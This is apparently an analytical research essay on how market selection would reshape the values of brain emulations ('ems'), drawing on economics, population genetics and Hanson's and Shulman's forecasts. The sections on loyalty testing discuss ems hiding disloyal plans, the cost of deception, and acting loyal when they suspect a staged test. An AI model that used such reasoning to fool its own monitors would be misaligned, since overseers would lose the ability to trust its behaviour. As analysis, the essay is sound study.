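This order of arrival is likely but not certain. If human-level AI is still 25 years away and Schons's optimistic date is right, AI and ems should arrive at about the same time. A long halt to AI research could also let ems come first. Even then, AI might follow after only a few doublings, and such a short era would affect the two kinds of selection very differently. In three doublings, or three months, a clan with an advantage of 0.2 would raise its share of wealth from 0.1% to less than 0.2%. In the same time, trainers could run about 20 rounds of an eleven-year course and trial, and employers could replace their workforces after each round.

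An estimate should give the shift in values over a full em era and state the probability of that era separately. A reader who gives a 5% chance to an era of 18 doublings could multiply the two and get 0.9 doublings, but selection would not run for 0.9 doublings in any likely future.

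## Check whether the market can see a value

Even thousands of rounds of selection have no effect on a value that neither helps nor hurts the ems who hold it. Employers compare what ems produce, what they cost and how much trouble they cause. A value affects hiring only if it changes an em's behavior in a way that shows up in one of those comparisons. Otherwise its selection advantage is zero, and only chance, retraining or a correlation with some useful skill can make it more or less common.

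In some economic models, individuals act on their own preferences but multiply according to their material payoffs. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, let every possible preference enter the population. Any established type can then coexist with a newcomer who has a different preference but behaves the same way, because both earn the same payoff. Tu and Juang therefore study which behaviour survives rather than which preference produces it.

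### Five questions about a value

To find out whether a value is neutral, imagine two ems who differ in that value and in nothing else, and ask these questions in order:

1. Do they work different hours, or with different effort?
2. Does the quality of their work differ?
3. Can an employer trust one more than the other?
4. Is one more willing to make copies that end after a task?
5. Do they spend money differently?

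If every answer is no, the value is neutral. A yes matters only if the difference appears in situations that employers sample. The numbers in the following examples are invented, except for the saving from short-lived copies.

An em who loves evenings with friends stops work 20 minutes early in a 12-hour day. Rivals who work the full day at the same daily cost have a productivity lead of $\ln(720/700)$, or 0.028. The lead almost vanishes if short-lived copies do the work, because only the template needs the evening off. When a thousand copies each work ten hours, a twelve-hour break for their template adds 0.12% to the total running time.

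Quality can be harder to see. A programmer who cares about tidy code takes 105 hours to write a program that a careless rival writes in 100. Later repairs take 20 hours for the tidy program and 30 for the other. The tidy programmer's total is 125 hours against 130, a lead of $\ln(130/125)$, or 0.039, but an employer who times only the writing would pick the careless one.

Suppose an employer spends 5% of a bookkeeper's cost on checking for theft. An honest bookkeeper could save the employer that 5%, but only if the employer can tell which bookkeepers are honest. If it can't, it checks everyone, and being trustworthy gives a bookkeeper no advantage in the market.

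A clan that refuses to supply short-lived copies has a much larger disadvantage. Even if such copies only halve costs, which is the low end of Hanson's estimate, the clan's rivals lead by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

How an em spends its wages usually makes no difference to its employer. An em who buys music does the same work as one who saves, although the buyer will own less over time. But if the em asks for extra pay to buy the music, and this raises its total cost by 3%, its employer has a reason to replace it.

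For an accountant's concern for wild animals, the answer to all five questions is no, provided that no client's accounts ever involve wild animals and the accountant doesn't ask for more pay to support the cause.

The table converts these gaps into selection advantages per doubling, using the earlier low, middle and high assumptions about the market.

| Behaviour | Direction | Low | Middle | High |
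|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 20 minutes early | Against | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Writes tidy code, if employers count repairs | For | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Needs no checking, if employers know it | For | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Refuses to make short-lived copies | Against | 0.35 | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| Asks for 3% more | Against | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Cares about wild animals | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusing to make short-lived copies costs so much that few ems with regular jobs would refuse. Selecting for ems who agree need not change much else about them. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one person argued that employers need only find people who would agree to make copies that earn low wages. If a large fraction of people would agree, employers give up little else by insisting on it. Suppose half of humanity would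 agree, and that agreeing is unrelated to productivity. The best 1,000 people from that half would be only 0.13 standard deviations less productive than the best 1,000 overall. If one person in ten would agree, the difference would be 0.43 standard deviations.

Another commenter expected egoists to consent readily, since they wouldn't identify with their copies. But each copy would be an egoist too, and the copy is the one that has to accept being ended.

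### What employers sample

Some values change behaviour only in rare situations. If a situation arises on a fraction $q$ of working days, the chance that a trial of $n$ days includes it at least once is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A 100-day trial has a 10% chance of including a situation that arises on one day in a thousand. If an employer instead tries out 7,200 copies for a day each, the chance is 99.9%, as long as each copy's day brings different events. Copying therefore makes it easy to find habits that show only in rare situations. It doesn't reveal how an em would act in situations that no trial includes, such as a court offering every em its freedom.

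The length of a trial also matters. Hanson's claims that breaks and wandering minds raise output are partly about what an employer can see. If he is right about breaks, an employer who compares copies with and without them over a full day will find that the rested copies do more, and selection will favour ems who like taking breaks.

The benefit of a wandering mind is easier to miss. Suppose an em spends 5% of its time daydreaming, and about once in a hundred days this reveals a problem that is worth ten days of work to find. The em is 5% more productive on average, but on most days it looks slow. A standard set of exercises would favour ems that don't daydream. Testing many copies would reveal the benefit only if the test contained hidden problems and the employer gave credit for finding them.

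Hanson expects many copies to work for only about an hour. Such a copy starts fresh, so it has little use for a break, and its stray thoughts are lost when it ends unless it writes them down. If his claim is right, these habits would therefore survive mainly in templates and in ems with long jobs.

### How strong incentives hide values

An em that wants more leisure but works as hard as its rivals gives its employer no reason to replace it. In a competitive market, many ems would probably behave this way because their employers could replace them if they fell behind.

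Suppose that stopping an hour early raises an em's chance of losing its post by $\pi$. If it values an hour of leisure at $v$ and the post at $V$, it keeps working as long as

$$v < \pi V$$

If $\pi$ is 1% and a post is worth as much to any em as 500 hours of leisure are to an average one, the right-hand side equals five average hours of leisure. Everyone who values leisure up to five times as much as the average em then works the same hours, and employers can't tell them apart when hiring. Fiercer competition would raise $\pi$ and widen this range, so competition that leaves ems less free time may also protect their desire for it.

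This weakens Scott Alexander's case for editing the wish away. If an em already resists the temptation to stop, removing the temptation gains its employer nothing. But resisting may take effort. If that effort reduces output by 1%, the selection advantage of the edit is 0.02 per doubling in the middle case and 0.16 in the high case. Over 24 doublings, the ratio of unedited to edited ems would fall by a factor of about 1.6 in the middle case and 46 in the high case.

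Ems who care most about the distant future are also hard to tell apart. One may want to endow an orchestra in a century and another to be the richest em in the city, but for now both have reason to work hard and save. They behave differently once they start to spend. A hidden value usually shows in an em's behavior when the incentive weakens, for instance when the em retires, comes into money or takes a job whose results nobody checks.

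### When it is costly to hide a value

Unlike an em who loves leisure, an em who plans to steal has to lie, and its success depends on how well employers can detect the plan.

The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, pointed out that blushing can be an asset. Because a blush gives a liar away, people will trust a known blusher with things they would not risk with anyone else. The honest bookkeeper likewise gains once the employer can recognise honesty.

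*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) shows that which outcomes are stable depends on whether individuals can observe one another's preferences. When they can, only efficient outcomes are stable, meaning that players don't miss gains they could have had by cooperating. When they can't, each player in a stable outcome must be getting the highest payoff it can, given what the others do. So in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, both cheat.

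Tu and Juang give an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cheating stops being stable if players have any chance of observing each other's preferences, because newcomers who cooperate can then find one another. But they also cite a model by Pardo (2017) in which mutual cheating is stable again if those observations are wrong often enough, so an unreliable loyalty test may be no better than having no test.

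Dishonest ems would also get better at passing as honest ones. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together. Each individual has a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels cost more but give a chance of fooling less sophisticated partners. When deception fails, the partners see what each other wants. The effective cost of deception is

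$$\min_n \frac{c_n}{q_n}$$

where $c_n$ is the cost of reaching level $n$ and $q_n$ the probability that someone at that level fools a partner at the lowest level. In most games where players can punish a cheat, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from cheating is smaller than this ratio.

Suppose hiding its intentions reduces an em's output by 2% and works a quarter of the time. On average, the em then gains from a theft only if it is worth more than 8% of output (2% divided by 0.25), so it would gain from a theft worth 10% but not from one worth 5%. If better tests cut the success rate to one in ten, the threshold rises to 20% and the em would gain from neither.

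### Testing saved copies for loyalty

Shulman proposes three ways to find out what an em wants: exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of its software. A result for one copy applies to every other copy of the same saved state.

Saved states would make lying very difficult. An interrogator could restart an em from the same saved state hundreds of times and ask a different question each time, and the em would have no memory of its earlier answers. Large clans would find lying even harder, because if each copy reveals its real feelings on one working day in 100,000, a clan with a million copies at work would reveal them about ten times a day.

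Direct observation is less certain to work. If engineers understand brains as poorly as Hanson assumes, they may not recognise disloyalty in one. Hanson does, however, expect ems to read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. He also expects archived copies to help courts establish what an em knew and intended. A surface reading might catch an em planning a theft, but could easily miss a grievance the em isn't thinking about.

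Staged situations have a different weakness. In Hanson's scenario, ems agree to spend some time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality. An em in an unusual situation will suspect a test and be especially loyal. Loyal and disloyal ems then behave alike, both in the simulation and in a real crisis that resembles a test. The employer gets the behaviour it wants but learns little about values, so hiring doesn't make loyal ems more common. The two groups would behave differently only if the disloyal ems became sure the situation was real.

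### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman thinks that competition would produce *superorganisms*, groups of related ems who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a talk at Oxford, compared them to social insects and to multicellular life. His argument runs as follows:

1. Ems who accept deletion are more productive, because employers can run copies from their best moments and discard failed experiments. An em who cares mainly about its own survival would try to escape.
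2. Some people already hold views that make deletion acceptable. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, and a copy made the night before preserves nearly all of that. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies.
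3. Training can strengthen this willingness. Even an em who cares only about its own descendants has a reason to make them care about one another, since that is the best way to get all of them looked after.
4. Because frequent replacement keeps the group's values fixed, its members can cooperate without courts, for instance by not flooding the market with copies of an improved template.
5. When wages barely cover the hardware, these advantages allow the group to outbid ems who work for themselves.
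6. A country could ban such groups, but if economies double within weeks, a country that allowed them might soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Others would have to lift their bans or submit.

Shulman illustrates the military advantage with a war in which whoever strikes first destroys the enemy but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. Self-concerned ems would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could rebuild its numbers with captured resources and would regard the losses as no worse than an ordinary day's deletions. He concludes that superorganisms would come to dominate unless some form of global governance prevented it.

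The argument predicts little about most values. Shulman writes that many combinations of values and beliefs could make an em willing to end its own existence. A soldier might do it for her country, a consequentialist because the replacement will do more good, and a follower of Parfit because he believes nothing that matters is lost. Employers would see that an em was willing but not why. Shulman therefore thinks that copies from one saved state could staff a police force that upholds a liberal constitution just as well as one that serves a permanent dictatorship.

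### Hanson's reply

Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, doubts that coordination requires so much shared value. Property, contracts and trade have long coordinated the work of farmers, even when farmers faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their land. Ems have an extra advantage because they can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. The copy starts with certain resources, and its life ends when it can no longer pay to keep running. Employers would select somewhat for people who accept such deals peacefully, but this selection would be much weaker than selection for devotion to a group.

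Shulman's ems would need property rights anyway, because copies of other people might rob or enslave them. Once a legal system can prevent such robbery and enslavement, extending it to disputes within a clan should take little extra effort.

Sharing values also has drawbacks. Shulman seems to picture values as a small file that every part of a large system can easily store. Hanson replies that values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. When parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Constantly replacing the parts with copies of one saved state could fix this, but, as Hanson argued earlier, the copies then couldn't keep adapting to different jobs. He also notes that evolution and culture have long been making people loyal to their teams, so increasing loyalty further would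 probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

As evidence, he notes that values are better integrated at smaller scales, in one brain more than in a family and in a firm more than in a nation. He concedes that workers copied from one trained em would find it a bit easier to coordinate, but sees no reason for this to extend to whole economies. A reader of his post added that shared values alone would not make ems a superorganism, because the value they share could be putting the individual first.

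The disagreement is about how much devotion adds once contracts are in place. Suppose only devoted ems could work as short-lived copies, and this tripled their output. The productivity gap would be 1.1, and in the middle case a devoted clan would grow from 0.1% of the work to half in just over three doublings. Now suppose self-concerned ems sign contracts to do the same work and lose only 2% of their output to brooding as the end approaches. The devoted clan would then need 173 doublings. If replacing every copy from one saved state also reduced the devoted clan's output by 3% through lost adaptation, the clan would shrink.

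For ordinary jobs, Hanson's account is more plausible. An employer can enforce a contract by switching off the hardware, and can choose people who don't find short lives upsetting. Shulman's argument is stronger where there is no court to appeal to, as in a coup, a war or the policing of a treaty between rival powers. He suggests that inspection teams made up of copies from each side, regularly reset to a saved state, could monitor such a treaty without passing on secrets. Soldiers, guards and inspectors are therefore the ems most likely to face strong selection for devotion, even if an accountant equally willing to have a short life gains nothing from devotion.

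## Trace the values that travel with selected skills

If the world's best accountant happens to care about wild animals, every employer who copies her for her accounting also copies that concern. The concern could then spread through most of the workforce even though it makes no difference to employers. Biologists call this hitchhiking, and ems would be unusually prone to it.

### Why hitchhiking is strongest in whole copies

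The standard model comes from Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*. A new gene variant gives its carriers an advantage of $s$ per generation. It first appears in one individual, whose chromosome also carries variant *a* of a neighbouring gene. Other individuals carry variant *A* of that gene, and neither *a* nor *A* affects survival. As the useful variant spreads, *a* spreads with it. *A* can survive only if recombination, the shuffling of genes between two parents, moves the useful variant onto a chromosome that carries *A*. If this shuffling separates the two genes in a fraction $c$ of offspring, and the population has $N$ members, the share of *A* that remains at the end, as a fraction of its original share, is roughly

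$$\frac{c}{s}\,\ln N$$

With an advantage of 10%, a population of a million and a $c$ of one in a thousand, *A* keeps about 13% of its original share. If $c$ is zero, *A* disappears.

For ems, $c$ is zero unless engineers learn to combine minds. A copy of a saved state has the template's skill at tax law, along with its religion, grudges and taste in music. The formula also has $s$ in the denominator, because a faster takeover leaves less time for other traits to separate from the selected skill, and there is no time when an employer loads a new template onto every machine overnight.

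A large population does little to protect neutral values. In one of Maynard Smith and Haigh's cases, a pair of neutral variants in a population of a million has a half-life of 158,000 generations under hitchhiking, compared with about a million generations under chance alone.

### A costly habit that spreads

Suppose a clan with 0.1% of the work produces 30% more per hour than its rivals. Because its founder was devout, every member stops 36 minutes early in a 12-hour day to pray, which reduces output by 5%. No other clan does this. The clan's overall lead is $\ln(1.3 \times 0.95)$, or 0.21, which in the middle case gives it an advantage of 0.42 per doubling. The clan does 14% of the work after 12 doublings and 96% after 24, so daily prayer spreads from one worker in a thousand to nearly all. In the low case, the clan's share would reach only about 1%.

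If prayer had varied independently of skill, the output lost to it would have put it at a disadvantage of 0.10 per doubling, and its odds would have fallen by a factor of about 12 over 24 doublings. In this clan, prayer would spread as long as it reduced output by less than 23%, the loss that would cancel the lead.

Talent alone would rarely make up for so large a loss of output. If productivity follows a bell curve, the best of eight billion people is likely to be only about 0.16 standard deviations ahead of the second best. If one standard deviation is worth 40% of output (an invented figure), that is a lead of about 6%, and the runner-up would get the job if a habit reduced the leader's output by more than that. A 30% lead would more probably come from training or an edit that rivals don't have yet. The founder's prayers would then spread because of something her trainers discovered, and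 only until other clans acquired it.

Bad values can spread in the same way. A clan that wins on its skill at contract law might spread generosity that the market would otherwise weaken, or it might spread contempt for biological humans. The losing clans' values become less common, including any that raised output. When employers copy a whole team of ten, a mediocre member's opinions spread too if the other nine are good enough.

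Hitchhiking also weakens selection for a value that helps only a little. According to *The reduction in fixation probability caused by substitutions at linked loci*, a variant with a small advantage $s$ does hardly better than a neutral one when there is no recombination and strongly favoured variants take over more often than about once every $1/s$ generations. In the earlier example, a programmer's care for tidy code had an advantage of 0.08 per doubling in the middle case, so $1/s$ is about 12 doublings. If a better template took over programming every few months, tidiness would survive only if the winning templates happened to have it.

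### Good variants that cannot combine

Microbes that reproduce by copying themselves also face clonal interference, in which two useful mutations that arise in different cells compete because no descendant can inherit both. One lineage has to lose, and its mutation is lost with it unless the same mutation happens again in the winning lineage.

*Pervasive genetic hitchhiking and clonal interference in forty evolving yeast populations* (Lang and colleagues, 2013) reports on 40 populations that were sequenced repeatedly over 1,000 generations. Mutations usually rose and fell in groups, and a group's success depended on all the mutations in it. *Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution* (McDonald, Rice and Desai, 2016) compares yeast that reproduced sexually with yeast that did not. The sexual populations adapted faster. Sex brought useful mutations together and separated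 harmful mutations from successful lineages that would otherwise have spread them through the whole population.

Clans would interfere with each other in the same way when an improvement exists only in a trained mind. If one clan of surgeons has developed better judgement and another steadier concentration, an employer who can't merge the two minds has to choose between them. But ems can share some improvements in ways that yeast can't. Trainers can put the second clan through the first clan's course, and engineers can try the same edit in both. Interference should therefore be strong only for improvements that nobody can describe.

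### Foxes bred for tameness

In hitchhiking, the value and the skill are linked only by being in the same mind. Traits can also change together because one underlying cause affects both. The best-known experiment on this began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes in Siberia solely for tameness.

Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the project from the start, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The first generation consisted of 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms. Each year the breeders kept only the tamest animals, about 5% of the males and 20% of the females, and did not train them. The share of pups in the tamest class, which seeks human contact and licks people as dogs do, reached 18% by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth.

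Other traits changed as well. A white star on the head appeared in about 12% of the tame foxes, compared with 0.7% of ordinary farm foxes, and a curled tail in 9%, compared with 0.8%. Floppy ears, which people often mention, were hardly more common, at 0.23% compared with 0.17%. Many biologists took the results as evidence of a domestication syndrome, a set of traits that appears in any species bred for tameness.

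*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred and handled foxes long before his experiment. A 1922 photograph from Prince Edward Island, described in the Science News article *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story we thought*, shows a farmer holding an apparently tame silver fox. Elinor Karlsson, the critique's senior author, said that the syndrome's traits were "preexisting in the population". Trut disputed the argument, though she accepted that some of the farm foxes, under 10%, were not very fearful or aggressive. A published reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origin but considers the critics' test for a domestication trait too strict.

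Researchers agree that the foxes became tamer and that some other traits became more common in them, but they disagree about the cause, and the two explanations would have different consequences for ems. If a common mechanism links tameness to white markings, every population bred for tameness should develop them. If the markings were already there and became more common by chance, depending on which foxes bred, another population might develop different markings or none. Likewise, a value that shares a cause with a skill should change in the same direction in every clan that employers choose for the skill, so the correlations in studies of job performance should predict the change. Correlations can't predict a hitchhiking value, because it depends on which person happened to be best at the skill.

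### How much one choice can specify

An employer could try to avoid unwanted values by choosing a person who has both the right skills and the right values, but the number of candidates limits how far this can go. Each requirement that half the remaining candidates meet halves the list. Eight billion people can be halved about 33 times before one is left, since $\log_2(8 \times 10^9)$ is 32.9. Choosing one person therefore supplies at most 33 bits of information. A requirement that one person in a hundred meets uses 6.6 bits, so five independent requirements of this kind use up all 33.

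The same limit applies to traits that vary by degree. If the traits are independent and follow bell curves, and $\delta_j$ is the number of standard deviations by which the choice is expected to raise trait $j$, then for a choice among $N$ people

$$\sum_j \delta_j^2 \le 2\ln N$$

For eight billion people, the right-hand side is 45.6.

| Number of traits raised equally | Largest average rise in each (standard deviations) |
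|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 |

An employer who wants ten independent skills at two standard deviations above average uses 40 of the 45.6. Spread over fifty values, the remainder would shift each by about a third of a standard deviation, so most of the chosen person's values would be close to a random draw from the human range. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that employers will design their workers' values, but it doesn't apply to values that correlate with the skills, because selecting for the skills shifts those values too without using any more of the 45.6.

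Later choices add to the total. Keeping the best of $N$ variants supplies at most $\log_2 N$ bits, which is about 10 for a thousand variants and 20 for a million. The 23 rounds of a million random edits in the earlier example could supply nearly 460 bits, many times more than the choice of whom to scan. In a long programme of edits and training, the number of bits matters less than whether the variants differ in the value at all and whether anyone scores them on it. If the test measures only output, the employer learns only what raises output.

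### Where the limit comes from, and objections to it

Biologists have argued about limits of this kind for decades. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured genetic information by how unlikely a result is by chance. He showed that this information accumulates in proportion to the fitness a population loses while better genes replace worse ones, and estimated that higher animals had gained about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

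Peck and Waxman (2025) object in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* that Kimura's measure can assign more than one bit to a choice between two states. By that measure, finding an em with a conviction that one person in a thousand holds takes 10 bits, even though a person either has the conviction or doesn't. Kimura's measure is still the useful one for someone choosing whom to scan, because requiring that conviction rules out 999 candidates in a thousand.

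In 1995, Robert Worden derived a speed limit for evolution: if each pair of parents has $N$ offspring, a species can gain at most about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation in the long run. With 16 offspring, of whom two survive, that is 3 bits. The physicist David MacKay replied in 1999 that a sexual species with a genome of $G$ bits can gain about $\sqrt{G}$ bits per generation, perhaps 10,000 for humans. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, answers that MacKay's model adds up the effects of separate genes, whereas real genes depend on one another. For example, a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme is missing, however good the others are. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a separate argument that began with Worden's result, but according to a summary on LessWrong, computer simulations did not support it.

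Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) give the most general treatment in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They prove that when selection acts weakly on many genes, the early limits were too strict by a factor that can be as large as the population size. But in the extreme case where only carriers of one variant reproduce, the information gained equals the cost of selection. If the variant starts in one of $N$ individuals, both equal $\log_2 N$.

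An employer who keeps one template and discards the rest is in that position. The dispute about sex doesn't affect ems that only copy themselves, because MacKay also found a limit for populations without recombination. It is about one bit per generation when the population doubles and the worse half dies. Slow competition among a fixed set of a thousand clans is also bound by the limit, because it can at most pick one of them, which takes about 10 bits.

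### Can a value come apart from a skill?

If a mind stored its values separately from its skills, an engineer could replace an emulated lawyer's values and keep her legal skills. Neuroscience offers some evidence for this separation and some for the doubts Hanson raised about it on Overcoming Bias.

The brain has areas that specialise in valuation. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 brain-imaging studies and found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, rises with how much a person values something, whether the reward is money or food. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can change moral judgement. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs and colleagues, 2007) reported that six patients with such damage were unusually willing to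 approve of harming one person directly to save several, although their intelligence and knowledge of moral rules were largely normal.

However, removing the area to weaken a worker's scruples would also make the worker worse at the job. *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation* (Eslinger and Damasio, 1985) describes an accountant known as EVR, who lost much of this region in an operation for a tumour. He still scored in the top few percent on intelligence tests, but he could no longer use those skills at work. He lost one job after another, went bankrupt, and could spend hours deciding where to eat.

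Reward signals also appear far beyond these areas. The International Brain Laboratory (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded more than 600,000 neurons in 139 mice that made simple choices for a reward, and found responses to the reward across much of the brain. A particular human value probably depends on more than reward signals. To care about wild animals, a person needs to know what they are and have memories and feelings about them, and no single area stores all of this. Editing the valuation areas might therefore weaken all of someone's motives, or a broad class of them, but be unable to remove one conviction and leave the rest.

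Experience can change values more precisely than surgery can. People convert to a new religion, leave a political party or stop eating meat, and go on doing their jobs about as well as before. For many values, this is better evidence than any brain scan that the value can change without loss of skill. It suggests that a trainer could sometimes persuade a clan to give up an expensive habit, although people usually change their minds for their own reasons.

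Where minds are tangled, the founder's values may look more useful than they are. Peck and Waxman discuss a model in which every site in a genome affects every other. In a genome of five million sites, evolution stops after about 17 improvements, because by then any single change lowers fitness. Selection then acts against change at every site, although nearly all sites still have their random starting contents. If em minds were like this, engineers would make a few improvements to a clan and then find that every further edit lowered output, including edits to values that had never helped anyone work. Real minds are surely less tangled, but the model shows why a failed attempt to remove a value is poor evidence that the work depends on it.

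### What would break the link

Engineers could separate a skill from the values that come with it if they could find an edit that changes one value and leaves the skill intact. They could also connect modules from different minds, as in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. An employer could then combine one clan's legal reasoning with another clan's motives, although values would still come with the skill to the extent that the modules had to fit one another. Merging two trained minds would have a similar effect if anyone could control which parts came from which mind.

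Even fairly rare recombination would matter. In the middle case, a clan with a 30% lead, 0.1% of the work and no costly habits has an advantage of 0.52 per doubling. Suppose that in each doubling engineers rebuild a fraction $c$ of workers, giving each the values of another worker picked at random. In Maynard Smith and Haigh's model, this is how other clans' values get into minds with the winning skill.

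| Workers rebuilt per doubling | Share of their former frequency that other clans' values keep |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% |
| 1 in 20 | 47% |

These figures assume that the other clans' values are neutral and that nobody chooses which values to pass on. Employers with the technology would choose, so recombination would also expose to selection the values that linkage had protected. Rivals of the devout clan could buy its skill without the habit of prayer, and in the middle case the habit would then start to decline at 0.10 per doubling.

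## Allow for chance when few people supply most workers

When employers copy whole minds, the values that spread with a skill depend on who happens to have it. With thousands of founders, these accidents would mostly average out, but a few dozen people may supply most em workers. Chance can affect the mix of values when engineers scan a limited number of people, later if some clans have better luck than others, and within a clan as copies live different lives. Chance is as likely to strengthen a value as to weaken it, so allowing for it widens the range of an estimate without moving its centre.

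### How many people the workforce represents

A thousand clans of very unequal size represent humanity less well than a thousand equal ones. If $q_i$ is clan $i$'s share of the work, the effective number of templates is

$$n_e = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}$$

With equal shares, $n_e$ is the number of clans. Suppose instead that five clans do 10% of the work each and the other 995 split the remaining half equally. The five add 0.05 to the sum of squared shares and the other 995 together add 0.00025, so $n_e$ is 19.9, about the same as for 20 clans with equal shares.

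Hanson's forecasts suggest a number of this size. In *The Future of Inequality* he looks at the market shares of food and sporting-goods brands, and finds that a few big firms hold most of the market in most product categories. He expects a few clans to dominate each occupation in the same way, partly because people prefer to deal with types they know well. Probably no clan would hold more than a third of the total. He expects firm sizes to follow Zipf's law, under which the second largest is half as big as the largest, the third largest is a third as big, and so on. If 300 clans divided the work this way, the largest would do 16% of it and $n_e$ would be 24.

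If 1 person in 100 holds some value, and employers pick $n$ people at random and copy them equally, the chance that none of them holds it is $0.99^n$. For a value that varies by degree, their average typically differs from the human average by $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations.

| Templates picked at random | Chance that a 1-in-100 value is missing | Typical error in an average value (standard deviations) |
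|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.22 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.03 |

The last column also works for unequal clans, with $n_e$ in place of $n$, but the middle column does not. Among the 1,000 unequal clans above, at least one small clan almost certainly holds the value, but there is a 95% chance that none of the five big ones does. In that case, only about 0.5% of workers hold the value. If one of the big five does hold it, over 10% of workers do. Rare values therefore tend to become either much rarer or much more common.

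They could also survive outside the workforce. In *Em Redistribution*, Hanson suggests that many, perhaps most, humans would pay to create a few ems and give them comfortable incomes, while only a few successful humans would give rise to large clans. Many well-off ems could then hold a conviction that hardly any working ems share.

A chance error of 0.22 standard deviations is small compared with the shift of 1.07 from choosing productive people when a value's correlation with productivity is 0.2. But chance matters more than that choice for any value whose correlation is below about 0.04. Chance also affects each value separately, so among fifty unrelated values, the one that moved furthest would typically be off by about 0.55 standard deviations, and nobody could predict which one.

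### Founder effects on two islands

A typhoon in the 1770s and the food shortage that followed killed most of the people on Pingelap, an atoll in Micronesia. *Health and Diet among People Living in an Isolated Area* puts the population at about 1,000 before the storm and about 30 after the shortage. *Naturally-occurring myopia and loss of cone function in a sheep model* puts the number of survivors at 20. One survivor, the future king, carried a mutation for achromatopsia, which causes total colour blindness and very poor sight in daylight. People who inherit the mutation from both parents have the disease. About 10% of the islanders now have it, and another 30% are carriers. *Retinal Cyclic Nucleotide-Gated Channels* puts the rate of the disease in the general population at about 1 in 30,000.

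Twenty people have 40 copies of the gene between them, so one faulty copy made up 2.5%. The modern figures imply about 25%. The founding therefore explains only part of the rise, and the faulty copy became ten times more common afterwards, even though the disease is a serious handicap. Most of that increase probably came while the population was still small, and a king may also have left more descendants than most people.

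On Norfolk Island in the Pacific, about 80% of permanent residents descend from the *Bounty* mutineers. *Variants in the human potassium channel gene (KCNN3) are associated with migraine* found migraine in 154 of 600 islanders (25.7%), compared with an estimated 12% in similar populations elsewhere. If susceptibility follows a bell curve, the islanders' average is about half a standard deviation higher, which is more than twice the shift that chance would typically produce with 20 founders. This result is probably unusual, because researchers are less likely to study islands with ordinary migraine rates.

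These effects shrink quickly as the number of founders grows. In simulations of small water animals, *Founder effects drive the genetic structure of passively dispersed aquatic invertebrates* found that starting with two founders instead of one halved the initial genetic differences between populations, and 50 founders almost removed them. The number of founders still made a difference after 4,000 sexual generations. In an em era of 12 to 24 doublings, a founder effect would fade little unless employers kept scanning new people.

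### Who gets scanned first

The first people scanned would not be a random sample, and Hanson expects that they and the first cities to support ems would gain advantages from being early. Nectome, a company that preserves brains for possible revival, shows how restricted that first group could be. *Less Dead*, its 2026 announcement, offers the procedure only to terminally ill people who plan ahead, travel to a preservation centre and use medical aid in dying, because the work has to start within 12 minutes of death. Clients can set conditions on revival by destructive uploading, such as waiting until a thousand other people have tried it and liked it. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation* describes the company's 2018 waiting list, which had about 25 people and required a refundable $10,000 deposit.

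Differences in who volunteers to be scanned could by themselves shift a value substantially. Suppose one person in a thousand would volunteer for a destructive scan, and willingness correlates at 0.3 with some value, such as indifference to tradition (both figures are invented). The volunteers would average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in willingness (the selection intensity), and therefore 1.0 standard deviation above the mean in that value. Employers who then chose the most productive volunteers would add a further shift.

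If only a few countries legalize destructive scans of healthy people, the first ems will reflect what is normal in those countries. A founding sample from a country whose average on some trait is half a standard deviation from the world's would be off by about that much, whether engineers scanned 20 citizens or 20 million. A larger sample reduces chance error but not this bias.

The bias might not last. In *The Future of Inequality*, Hanson notes that early adopters seem to have gained less from each new mode of growth than from the last, partly because people have become better at sharing information and latecomers can catch up. Later scans of young people would also dilute the first sample. A clan with a 30% lead in productivity could displace an early clan from another country within the era if the market is at least moderately responsive, but a clan with only a small lead might not.

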